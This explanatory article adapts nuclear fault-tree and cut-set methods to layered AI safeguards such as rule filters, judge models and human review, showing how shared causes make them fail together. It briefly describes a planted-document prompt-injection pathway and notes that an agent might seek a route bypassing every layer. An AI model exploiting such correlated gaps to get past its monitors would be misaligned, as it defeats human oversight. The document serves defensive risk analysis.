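# Finding correlated failures across layered AI safety measures by raising error probabilities

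## Why several safeguards can fail together

Defence in depth means using several protective measures against an accident, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Nuclear plants rely on it, and AI developers have adopted it. A company might put a rule filter in front of a model, have a second model judge each answer, and require a human to approve risky actions. Each of these is a safeguard layer, a measure that can stop a harmful action or output by itself.

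Layered safeguards give less protection when they tend to fail together, and testing each layer separately does not show how often that happens. Nuclear risk analysts faced this problem decades ago with reactor operators' errors. They developed a procedure for finding combinations of errors that a standard calculation would discard, and in principle an analyst could apply it to layered AI safeguards.

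In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth when it describes its protections against misuse, and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Dung and Mai argue for this approach because every known technique fails under some conditions, while catastrophic risks require more reliability than any one technique is likely to offer. They use the Swiss cheese model, common in safety research, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

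### Multiplying the failure rates

Take a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. Now replace it with ten much worse ones, each of which fails one time in ten, and suppose that harm requires all ten to fail together. If the failures are independent, Dung and Mai calculate, the probabilities multiply:

0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.0000000001

Suppose each of ten layers fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten layers fail is one in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, it is 0.1, the same as for one layer alone and ten times worse than for a single safeguard that fails with probability 0.01.

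Real stacks usually lie somewhere in between. For two layers A and B, the exact rule is:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Simple multiplication uses B's overall failure rate instead of its failure rate when A has already failed. This is correct only when A's failure makes no difference to B's chances. With ten layers, even a small shared weakness can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that one harmful case in a thousand has some feature that gets it past every layer. The joint probability, meaning the probability that all ten layers fail together, is then at least 0.001. That is ten million times the 0.0000000001 that multiplication gives, and adding an eleventh layer that misses the same cases would not lower this minimum.

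Failures are dependent when one makes another more or less likely. The kind of dependence that matters most here is common-cause failure, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in its glossary of risk terms as the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause.

If one tired person packed both a skydiver's main parachute and the reserve, a single mistake could ruin both, and the reserve would be most likely to fail on the jump where the skydiver needs it. If different people had packed them on different days, a fault in one would be poor evidence of a fault in the other. Dependence can also help, because a skydiver who finds a fault in the main parachute before boarding will probably check the reserve more carefully.

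Failures with a common cause can look different. In one example from the NRC glossary, faulty bearings disable two emergency diesel generators, but one never starts while the other starts and then stops. So an analyst who sees two layers fail in different ways cannot conclude that the causes were different. When NRC staff assess the seriousness of a deficiency at a nuclear plant, the increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

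### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree shows which failures combine to cause an accident, so that analysts can calculate the risk of a system with many parts. It is a logic diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and breaks it down into the failures that could produce it. AND gates and OR gates connect the failures. The outcome above an AND gate occurs only if everything below the gate occurs, while any one of the failures below an OR gate is enough.

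The NRC glossary itself uses a parachute jump as an illustration, and a simplified version of it needs only four failures. The top event is that neither parachute opens properly. For that to happen the main must fail AND the reserve must fail. The reserve fails if it tangles OR if nothing deploys it, and nothing deploys it if the ripcord breaks AND the automatic activation device fails too. In one line:

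Top event = main fails AND (reserve tangles OR (ripcord breaks AND device fails))

A cut set is any combination of failures that causes the top event. It is minimal if, after removing any one failure, the rest no longer cause the top event. "Main fails, reserve tangles, ripcord breaks" is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the ripcord is irrelevant once the reserve has tangled. Discarding such combinations shortens the list a good deal. In another NRC example, with five pumps in two systems, about twenty combinations of pump failures reduce to six pairs. From here on, "cut set" means a minimal one.

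The parachute tree has two. Suppose, using invented figures, that the main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps, the reserve tangles once in 1,000, the ripcord breaks once in 1,000, and the device fails once in 100.

| Cut set | Probability if the failures are independent |
|---|---|
| Main fails, reserve tangles | 1 in 1 million |
| Main fails, ripcord breaks, device fails | 1 in 100 million |

Adding the two gives the approximate probability of the top event, about 1.01 in a million. Analysts' software normally uses a slightly more accurate formula than addition. That formula still double-counts a little, as Weglian (2026) explains in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute. The error is very small when failure probabilities are below one in a thousand, but it can become significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

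The list of cut sets is often more useful than the total probability, because it shows what needs fixing. Weglian works through a small tree with six failures and five cut sets, one of which consists of a single failure. The top event has a probability of about 1 in 100. Removing that single failure lowers the probability to about 1 in 10,000, so work on the other five would make almost no difference until that one was fixed.

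### What truncation leaves out

It is easy to list every cut set for a parachute, but impossible for a large reactor model. In *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014) counted the cut sets in a model of reactor core damage that contained 89 human errors. They found 301 cut sets with a calculated frequency above one in a million, 40,239 above one in a billion, and 1,584,636 above one in a trillion. For this count, they set the probability of every human error to 1, which puts more combinations above each cutoff than ordinary values would. Their software could not handle a second model, with 160 human errors, at the same settings.

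Analysts therefore set a truncation limit, and the software drops every cut set whose calculated probability or frequency is below it. To check that the limit is low enough, they usually lower it and see whether the total changes. Grobbelaar and colleagues accept a limit once a further tenfold reduction would add less than 5 percent to the total.

This is sensible when failures are independent. In the parachute example, a limit of one in ten million would remove the second cut set and lower the total calculated risk by about 1 percent. But suppose one technician services the whole rig, and on one jump in 100,000 a skipped inspection leaves the main badly packed, the ripcord frayed and the activation device with a flat battery. The second cut set then has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000, about ten times the calculated risk from everything in the tree. The software has already dropped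 this cut set because it compared the limit with a product of probabilities that assumes independence.

The same technician's carelessness may well affect the first cut set too. The analyst can still correct that combination's probability because it is on the list, but nobody will correct a combination that is no longer there.

The bias is systematic because each additional failure in a cut set multiplies the product by another small number, however closely the failures are connected. Long combinations therefore tend to fall below the limit first. If two cut sets are equally likely in reality, the one that is likely because of a shared cause will have the smaller product, and the software will drop it first. The stability test doesn't detect this, because lowering the limit restores the missing combinations only at their tiny independent values. The total hardly changes, so the analyst concludes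 that nothing important was missing.

### Why operator errors forced the issue

The problem is most acute for human errors. A human failure event (HFE) is a failure in the model where people don't take a needed action or take it incorrectly. For example, a technician might leave a valve shut after maintenance, or a control-room crew might not start a pump during an emergency. The analyst assigns each such event a human error probability (HEP).

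Errors of this kind are rarely independent. The same crew, following the same procedure under the same stress, may have to take several actions within minutes, and if it has misunderstood what is wrong with the plant, it can get all of them wrong. Grobbelaar and colleagues give an example with three errors whose separate probabilities are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the errors were independent, the probability of all three would be 1 in 100 million. When the effect of each error on the others is taken into account, the probabilities become 0.01, 0.5 and 0.06, and their product is 3 in 10,000, which is 30,000 times higher.

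A cut set in a reactor model usually contains other events too. Suppose the three errors matter only after a fault that occurs once in a hundred years, and only if a piece of equipment with a one in a thousand chance of failure has also failed. If we assume independence, the cut set has a frequency of one in ten trillion per year, so a limit of one in a trillion removes it, even though its realistic frequency is 3,000 times that limit.

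Analysts began to face this in the 1970s, when they invented probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates risk by modelling the combinations of events that lead to an accident and their probabilities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chances and consequences of a major reactor accident. Because there was no record of meltdowns to count, Rasmussen proposed to estimate the risk from the failures of individual components, using fault trees like those NASA and aircraft manufacturers had already developed. The NRC's resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scope PRA. The method is now used well beyond reactors, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that it assumes analysts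 can specify most failure modes in advance, an assumption that fits AI systems poorly.

The study's data were thin, its executive summary expressed more confidence than the calculations could support, and the Commission disavowed that summary, as the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts. Critics also objected to the finding that small leaks of reactor coolant posed more risk than large ones. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed in 1979. After the plant lost its main feedwater supply, a relief valve opened and failed to close, causing a small leak of reactor coolant. The operators misdiagnosed it and throttled back the emergency cooling pumps, and much of the core melted. Hamza's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, treats the accident as support for the finding about small leaks and for the weight that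 Rasmussen's team had given to human action.

That team had already declined to treat operator errors as independent, because multiplying several human error probabilities gives implausibly small numbers. If a crew fails one time in a hundred at each of four tasks, multiplying implies that it would fail at all four only once in 100 million attempts. Few people who have watched a crew work from a mistaken diagnosis would believe that figure. The team called the connection between errors "coupling", and Hamza traces most later methods for handling dependence back to this early work.

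The US standard for reactor PRAs now requires analysts to identify combinations of human failure events and evaluate them for dependence. Grobbelaar and colleagues stress that this has to happen before truncation, which may remove the combinations that most need attention. Analysts therefore begin by setting the human error probabilities far too high, often at 1.0, so that multiplying them doesn't put combinations of errors below the truncation limit. They then judge which of the resulting combinations contain errors that share a cause. Finally, they replace the raised values with realistic joint probabilities that include the dependence before calculating the risk.

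## Modelling a set of AI safeguards as a fault tree

An analyst has to list the possible failures before searching for combinations of them. Starting from the top event, the analyst asks what could immediately cause it, asks the same about each cause, and stops at events that need no further explanation. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a handbook that the NRC issued in 1981 as the leading technical guide to fault trees.

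### Choosing the top event and the layers

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fault tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. Its branches include convincing synthetic media, human overseers who miss the fakes, and recommendation algorithms that spread them. Most of those events are outside any one developer's control, so a tree for examining a developer's own safeguards needs a narrower top event.

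Later calculations will reuse the following invented example. A company's AI agent can change customer records and run commands on the company's servers. Every action it proposes must pass a rule filter, a judge model and a human reviewer, any one of which can block it. The top event is that a harmful action proposed by the agent takes effect. The tree begins after the agent has proposed a harmful action, so every probability in it is per harmful proposal. The analyst can multiply the result by how often the agent proposes harmful actions at the end.

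A safeguard belongs in the tree as a layer only if it could stop this outcome by itself and in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct the safeguards that a typical frontier developer might put around its internal coding agents. They include limits on what the agent can reach, automated monitoring that passes some cases to human auditors, human review of code before it joins the codebase, and channels through which employees can report concerns. If a command takes effect in seconds, neither a reporting channel nor a monitor that raises the alarm half an hour later is a layer against it. The paper questions whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. The auditors examine only a minority of cases in depth, so the most likely reason for the audit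 layer to fail may be that nobody picked the case for audit.

Which layers matter also depends on the kind of harm. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model the protections around an insurance company's question-answering assistant, using illustrative detection rates. If the harm is that the assistant fetches a document the user has no right to see, the model's own training, the input classifier and the output filter stop none of the cases. Only access control on the documents helps, and it misses 2 percent. An analyst who used average miss rates for the other three protections would greatly underestimate the probability of this harm.

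### Listing how each layer fails

Each layer in the example can fail by making a wrong decision, and also by never getting the chance to make one.

| Layer | Failure | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | R1: a gap in the rules lets the action through | 0.05 |
| Rule filter | R2: a faulty release has disabled the filter | 0.001 |
| Judge model | J1: the judge misjudges the action as safe | 0.05 |
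| Judge model | J2: a release has detached the judge from the agent | 0.001 |
| Human review | H1: the reviewer wrongly approves the action | 0.05 |
| Human review | H2: a release has switched off the routing to reviewers | 0.002 |

The value for R2 means that one harmful proposal in a thousand arrives while the filter is off. If such proposals arrive evenly through the year, the filter is off for about nine hours a year. On the same assumption, the value for H2 corresponds to about 18 hours a year without routing.

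*The CASE Framework* (2026) gives a reason to include release failures, which are easy to overlook if one thinks of safeguards mainly as classifiers. The paper categorises publicly reported AI incidents by the part of the organisation that could first have interrupted them. Of the incidents it assigns to the controls around a single agent, 68 percent also involved supervision and 83 percent also involved engineering operations. These shares depend on how the paper categorises incidents and on which incidents became public, so they can't be used as probabilities in a tree, but they suggest that a tree without operational failures would leave out much of what goes wrong.

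H1 covers several problems too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's outputs. A fuller tree could give each its own event.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sorts failures into technical components, operational loops, the agent's conduct, and the network and governance around it. Using these categories as a checklist makes omissions less likely. For the judge model, an analyst might list that it misreads the action, that a software release disconnected it, that the agent gave it a misleading justification, and that nobody was responsible for setting its threshold. An analyst who considered only the judge's accuracy could easily miss the last two.

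### The eight combinations

The logic of the example fits on one line:

Top event = (R1 OR R2) AND (J1 OR J2) AND (H1 OR H2)

Each cut set contains one failure from each layer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cut sets. If the failures are independent, the probability of each cut set is the product of its three failure probabilities.

| Cut set | Independent product | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| R1, J1, H1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 8,000 |
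| R1, J1, H2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 200,000 |
| R1, J2, H1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 400,000 |
| R2, J1, H1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 400,000 |
| R1, J2, H2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million |
| R2, J1, H2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million |
| R2, J2, H1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 20 million |
| R2, J2, H2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 500 million |

The total is about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one harmful proposal in 7,400. With 100 harmful proposals a year, the company would expect one to get through about every 74 years. Three wrong decisions in a row account for 92 percent of the total, so a manager reading the table would spend the safety budget on better rules, a better judge and better-trained reviewers. The combination of three release failures has the lowest probability, so a truncation limit would remove it first.

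Nobody needs truncation for eight combinations. But ten layers with four failures each would produce 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million.

### Why one event per layer is too few

Calculations for AI systems often give each layer a single miss rate. For instance, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) pairs a person who misses 20 percent of hazards with an AI assistant that misses 30 percent, and multiplies the two rates to get a joint miss rate of 6 percent. The paper's case for such pairings depends on human and AI errors being only weakly correlated, which can't be checked from the two overall rates.

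Treating each layer in the example as a single event in the same way gives failure probabilities of about 0.051, 0.051 and 0.052. Their product is again 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, so the total doesn't show that seven of the eight cut sets are missing. The only one left is "filter fails, judge fails, review fails". An engineer can't tell from it whether those failures share a cause, because that depends on how each layer fails. With six events, the engineer can see that R2, J2 and H2 are all release failures and examine the release process.

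Wrong decisions can also share causes. Darapaneni and colleagues multiply miss rates for their insurance assistant, then list cases where multiplying them isn't valid. A judge from the same model family as the model it checks may fail on the same input. If the input classifier can't parse transliterated Telugu, the output classifier probably can't either. To represent a shared weakness like that, the analyst has to remove it from the general miss rate and make it a separate event.

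### Modelling support that several layers use

When an analyst already knows that several layers depend on the same thing, its failure should go into the tree as one event, repeated under the same name beneath every layer it can disable. Let C stand for a single bad release that disables the filter, detaches the judge and switches off the routing all at once. The tree becomes:

Top event = (R1 OR R2 OR C) AND (J1 OR J2 OR C) AND (H1 OR H2 OR C)

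If C happens, all three brackets are true, so the expression simplifies to:

Top event = C OR [(R1 OR R2) AND (J1 OR J2) AND (H1 OR H2)]

C is now a cut set by itself. If it affected more than one harmful proposal in 7,400, it would add more risk than the other eight cut sets together.

The example leaves C out on purpose, to represent a case where three teams each described their own layer and listed a release failure without knowing that the others had done the same. The shared cause then appears in the tree only as three events that look unrelated, and searching with raised error probabilities is a way to link them.

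A grid of layers and supports can reveal some of these connections earlier. *Looking Forward* (2025), on the reliability of AI agents, recommends this kind of explicit mapping for the whole stack, from hardware up to the agent. For a company like the one in the example, part of the grid might look like this:

| Support | Rule filter | Judge model | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release process | Delivers the rules | Connects the judge to the agent | Sets which actions go to a reviewer |
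| Activity log | No role | Shows the judge the agent's earlier steps | Shows the reviewer the same steps |
| Base model | No role | Runs the judge | Writes the summary that the reviewer reads |
| Safety policy | Source of the rules | Source of the judge's instructions | Source of the reviewer's guidance |

A shared base model is harder to represent than a shared release process because it rarely fails outright. Instead, it misreads certain kinds of input and handles the rest well. The event to repeat in the tree is therefore "this action is of a kind that the base model misreads", and its probability is the share of harmful proposals that fit this description. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses illustrative figures for a caregiver robot to show how such overlap could make joint failure more likely. The robot's three safety layers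 fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, so if they failed independently, all three would fail together with probability 0.0004. To allow for a shared language model, the paper assumes that any two layers fail together with probability 0.02 and all three with probability 0.004, ten times the independent value.

People and documents are supports too. Carlucci and colleagues found that published sources describe four automated controls on coding agents in some detail: access control, a list of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxing. The sources don't identify who writes the policy that each control enforces, though Carlucci and colleagues note that such people may well exist inside the companies. All four controls could work as designed while enforcing the same mistaken policy. Code reviewers would be unlikely to catch a gradual loosening of that policy, because they look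 at changes one at a time.

### How much detail to include

*PFL* (2023) defines a basic event in a fault tree as one that needs no further refinement, which leaves the analyst to decide when to stop splitting failures. A workable rule is to split a failure if one of its parts could share a cause with another layer, and to leave it whole if splitting would only produce events whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Splitting R1 into a hundred missing rules would help only if the judge or the reviewers had some of the same gaps. H1 is a better candidate because one of its parts, "the reviewer relied on the judge's verdict", links it directly to J1. In a real analysis, that part should be its own event.

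Many of the 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on doubted that current data justify more complex risk models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of events. Five events form ten pairs, and ten events form 45. The six events in the example form 15 pairs, 12 of which link events in different layers. Most current AI risk models avoid the problem by assuming independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

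*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) proposed fault trees for AI systems but cautioned that they become unwieldy for large systems and barely capture time. In the example, R2 and J2 leave an action unchecked by both the filter and the judge only if the two outages overlap. Multiplying the fractions of time that the filter and the judge are out gives the right expected overlap if the outages happen at unrelated times, but far too little if both start with the same release.

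### The PRA for AI framework

Nuclear analysts combine fault trees with event trees, which start from an initiating event and trace what follows if each protection succeeds or fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes AI risk modelling as still at an early stage compared with this practice.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents one detailed adaptation, a framework called PRA for AI, with a spreadsheet workbook that guides assessors through it. It covers far more than a set of safeguards. Assessors look for ways an AI system might harm people, society or the biosphere, and the framework is designed to cover more threats in less depth.

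Assessors start from a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which has four top-level categories: capabilities (such as planning), domain knowledge (such as biochemistry), affordances (such as internet access), and the impact domains where harm would occur. For each aspect, they hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this one reached the highest level plausible for the system. They consider competence and incompetence separately because a system can cause harm by doing a dangerous task well or a useful one badly.

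They then connect each hazard to a harm through a risk pathway, a chain of causes that they can trace forwards from the system or backwards from the harm. In one example, an assistant draws on a library of documents, and an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider. Assessors estimate the steps of a pathway in sequence, as in this simplified formula:

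P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so the formula doesn't assume independence.

Assessors choose among nine likelihood bands instead of giving point values. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. There are also six severity bands, and a fixed table converts each pair of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If several scenarios fall under the same group of aspects, the workbook reports the highest level so that milder scenarios don't dilute it. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because exact figures would suggest a precision that nobody has for unprecedented events. Coarse bands would still show a serious error about independence. The 30,000-fold gap in Grobbelaar and colleagues' reactor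 example, for instance, spans more than four powers of ten.

Assessors may use fault trees, among other techniques, to work backwards from a harm, and they record the system's existing safeguards when they describe it. A tree like the one above could give the probability of one step in the pathway to that harm, in which the safeguards fail once the agent has proposed something harmful.

### Whether AI failures can be listed in advance

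Wisakanto and colleagues explain why they did not draw a component tree of the AI model. An engineer can assess a power grid by diagramming its generators, lines, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates. Despite much research into how neural networks work internally, nobody can divide one into parts like these. A model's behaviour also changes with fine-tuning and new releases, so failure rates go out of date. A capable system may even fail in ways its designers never anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

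Jackson and colleagues doubt that analysts can identify most of an AI system's failure modes beforehand, because large language models operate in open-ended settings and their outputs can look right even when something has failed.

Carlucci and colleagues also set fault trees aside because they trace accidents to failed parts, while harm can also come from parts that each work as intended but interact badly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute many failures of complex systems to such interactions, including the Three Mile Island accident. In the AI company, the judge might pass borderline actions because a person will look at them, while the reviewer approves them because the judge has passed them. An analyst who notices this can add it to the tree, but drawing the tree won't necessarily reveal it. Carlucci and colleagues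 use methods that model control and feedback between people and machines, which are better suited to finding such interactions. A fault tree could then show how these interactions combine with other failures.

These objections apply most strongly to a fault tree of the model itself. The example starts after the agent has proposed a harmful action, so the analyst doesn't have to explain why the agent proposed it. The safeguards around the model are easier to divide into components. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that component analysis can work for traditional software with well-defined modules. Touzet and colleagues cite a similar contrast between AI models and web search engines, whose developers can explain what individual components do and investigate why a particular result appeared. R2, J2 and H2 are failures of ordinary software, and anyone with access to the filter can read its rules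 and look for the gaps that cause R1.

Bloomfield and Rushby would design systems to take advantage of this difference. They think it is infeasible to understand the inside of a neural network well enough to guarantee its behaviour, so they propose guarding it with simpler systems, ending in conventional components that engineers can verify to a high standard. A fault tree can properly describe more of a company's safeguards when more of them are components of this kind.

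J1 doesn't fit it, because the judge is a neural network too and nobody can list all the reasons it might misjudge an action. The practical course is to keep J1 as one event and measure the judge's miss rate on test cases, but the result holds only for harmful actions like those in the test. If the agent proposes a kind of harm that the testers never imagined, the probability of J1 could be close to 1, and the people who wrote the rules and trained the reviewers may not have imagined that harm either. The tree also leaves out any route to the company's servers that avoids all three layers, until somebody thinks to add it. An attacker or the agent itself might look for such a route.

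## Raising error probabilities to find hidden combinations

Requirement QU-C1 of the US standard for reactor PRAs addresses wrongly discarded combinations. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, explain that analysts must recalculate the model with high human error probabilities to identify potentially important cut sets containing several human errors. Under a companion requirement, QU-C2, they must then examine those errors for dependence. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the standard jointly with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. According to ANS, the current edition, from 2024, expands only two requirements of the 2022 edition, neither of which is QU-C1.

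Presley and colleagues caution that a cut set an analyst has found can still fall below the limit again in the final calculation. This can happen if the analyst wrongly treats its errors as independent, or splits a task into so many small steps that the product of their error probabilities becomes unreasonably low.

### Why a probability of 1.0 works

An error raised to 1.0 stays in the cut set but no longer lowers its calculated probability, which becomes the product of the other events' probabilities. If those events are independent, the cut set can't be more likely than this product, however strongly the errors depend on one another. So the analyst can safely drop a cut set that falls below the limit even with its errors at 1.0.

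In the earlier reactor example, a limit of 10⁻¹² per year removed the cut set with three operator errors, because its calculated frequency was only 10⁻¹³ when the errors were treated as independent. If all three error probabilities are set to 1.0, the frequency depends only on the initial fault and the equipment failure, and it rises to 10⁻⁵ per year, far above the limit. That is more than 3,000 times the realistic frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁹, which allows for dependence, but the combination now stays on the list and analysts can work out its frequency correctly.

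### The search step by step

Grobbelaar and colleagues describe the search for two programs that are common in the nuclear industry: CAFTA, which solves fault trees, and the HRA Calculator, which analyses human errors. The analyst first needs to know the truncation limit at which the ordinary model converges, for example 10⁻¹² per year. The search then goes as follows:

1. Set the probability of every error that operators could make after an accident has begun to 1.0.
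2. Solve the model at a loose limit, such as 10⁻⁶, and then at lower and lower limits towards 10⁻¹².
3. If the software can't reach 10⁻¹², reduce the raised values by 0.1 and try again, but never take an error below its ordinary probability.
4. Stop when the model solves at 10⁻¹² or when the raised values have come down to 0.1.
5. Load the cut sets into the HRA Calculator, which extracts every distinct combination of human errors.

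There are usually far fewer combinations than cut sets, because the same two or three errors can occur together with many different equipment failures. Each combination stays linked to the cut sets it came from, so an analyst can look up the accident in which two errors occur when judging whether they are connected.

The smaller of Grobbelaar and colleagues' two reactor models contains 89 human errors. With every error probability set to 1.0 and a limit of 10⁻¹², it produced about 1.6 million cut sets but only 1,292 combinations of errors, which is a manageable number. The 89 errors could form 3,916 pairs, so most pairs never appeared together in a cut set above the limit.

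The larger model, with 160 human errors, could not be solved at those settings, so the analysts lowered the error probabilities to 0.1 and accepted a looser limit of 10⁻¹¹. This gave 1,317,312 cut sets, slightly fewer than the smaller model had, but almost 19 times as many combinations of errors (24,331). Since 160 errors can form only 12,720 pairs, more than 11,000 of these combinations must contain three or more errors.

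### What a lower raised value can miss

Reducing the raised values weakens the guarantee, and it does so most for long combinations. If every error has the same raised value, the software in effect assumes the following joint probabilities:

| Raised value | Two errors | Three errors | Six errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

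The search protects a combination from being wrongly truncated only if its real joint probability is no higher than the figure in the table. The three errors in the reactor example have a joint probability of 0.0003, so raising each error's probability to 0.1 is enough to protect them. But if a single misdiagnosis led a crew to make six errors, also with a joint probability of 0.0003, the software would treat that combination as 300 times less likely than it is, even with each error set to 0.1.

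Grobbelaar and colleagues advise against setting error probabilities below 0.1 because the search would then find too few combinations. A comparison in *How to incorporate human failure event recovery into minimal cut set generation* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2022) suggests that even 0.1 can be too low. It used a model from a real plant assessment with 6,659 events, 134 of them human errors, solved at a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

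| Human error probabilities | Run time | Cut sets | Combinations of errors | Longest combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values | 23 seconds | 32,400 | 84 | 4 errors |
| Raised to at least 0.1 | 84 seconds | 1,495,524 | 1,343 | 5 errors |
| Raised to at least 0.5 | 1,125 seconds | 15,381,642 | 4,648 | 6 errors |

Jung and colleagues also solved the model with their own method, which builds dependent probabilities into the tree before the software looks for cut sets. This left 368 combinations above the limit, more than four times as many as with the ordinary values. Two of the 368 contained six errors, and the run at 0.1 found no combinations of that length, so it missed at least those two. The run at 0.5 found combinations of six errors, but it took 13 times as long as the run at 0.1, and most of the combinations it found would fall below the limit once the analysts put in realistic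 probabilities.

The right error probability depends on the model. *Optimization of Initial Value Settings for Human Error Probability* (Kanda, Ihara and colleagues, 2024) tested different values for Unit 2 of the Shimane nuclear plant in Japan. With the errors at 1.0 and a limit of 10⁻¹¹, the analysis took about 140 minutes on a laptop. At 0.7, it finished sooner and kept the same cut sets in the final results, but at 0.6 some were missing. Since 0.6 was too low for this reactor, Grobbelaar and colleagues probably missed some combinations in their larger model, where they found 24,331 at 0.1.

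### Computing limits and missed combinations

Raising error probabilities and lowering the truncation limit both take more computing power, so doing one leaves less for the other. With error probabilities set to 1.0, Kanda and colleagues could solve the Shimane model at a truncation limit of 10⁻¹², but at 10⁻¹³ the calculation failed with a processing error.

He, Bäckström and Krcal (2016), in *Integrated HRA Dependency Treatment in PSA*, describe a problem that is easier to overlook than a failed run. With human error probabilities set to 0.9, a plant model may produce millions of cut sets and reach the maximum number the user has set. The software then raises the truncation limit during the calculation, so an analyst who asked for every cut set above 10⁻¹² may get a list that stops well above that value. The analyst should check which limit the software used.

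Analysts' time is often more limited than computing time. Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies*, note that the search for combinations typically begins when an update of the plant model is nearly finished and the schedule is already tight. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, report that the search usually yields thousands to tens of thousands of combinations, all of which someone has to evaluate. At five minutes each, 24,331 combinations would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Software therefore applies standard rules to all of them, and people look closely at the most important ones.

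Some combinations that the search misses turn up later, when the analyst solves the model again with different settings. Nobody has worked out a joint probability for them, so the software needs a default. Grobbelaar and colleagues leave the error probabilities in these combinations at 1.0, which can greatly inflate the total risk but makes the missing joint probability hard to overlook. Jung and colleagues keep the ordinary probability of the earliest error and set the others to 1.0, while He and colleagues suggest keeping the lowest probability instead.

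These defaults give very different answers. In the reactor example, the three errors ordinarily have probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. Leaving them all at 1.0 gives a joint probability of 1, keeping the earliest gives 0.01, and keeping the lowest gives 0.0001. Keeping the lowest is the default of He and colleagues, who intend it to be conservative, but here it gives a third of the 0.0003 that Grobbelaar and colleagues calculated with dependence. It is lower because 0.0001 is the second error's probability when the crew hasn't already made an error. After the first error, that probability is 0.5.

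No default helps with a combination that never turns up at all.

### Lowering the limit instead

An analyst could leave the error probabilities unchanged and lower the truncation limit until the missing combinations appear. Park and Jung, in *A New Process for Dependency Analysis of Human Reliability Analysis*, describe two methods in current use, this one and raising the probabilities. They consider both slow and incomplete.

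Lowering the limit is less selective because it lets in every unlikely cut set, including vast numbers that contain only equipment failures or a single human error. In the first model of Grobbelaar and colleagues, each of the last two tenfold reductions in the limit more than tripled the number of cut sets on the list. Combinations of errors also keep the tiny probabilities calculated by treating the errors as independent, so they appear near the bottom of a list of millions, where an analyst has no particular reason to look.

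Lowering the limit hardly works for long combinations. Suppose a company has ten safeguard layers, each with a release failure that has a probability of 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten occur is 10⁻³⁰. That is 18 orders of magnitude below a limit of 10⁻¹², the lowest used for any reactor model described here. If each failure's probability were set to 1.0, the combination would be at the top of the list.

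Park and Jung propose a third approach, in which the software compares the limit with the probability of the first error instead of the product of all the error probabilities. A crew can't make all the errors in a combination more often than it makes the first one, so the first error's probability is an upper bound for the whole combination, and the software can't wrongly drop a combination by using it. When the order of the errors varies between accidents, the software uses the highest probability among them. This approach gives the same protection as setting every error probability to 1.0 but keeps far fewer irrelevant cut sets. Park and Jung demonstrated it on a small tree with four equipment failures and five human errors, and left its use on real plants for later work.

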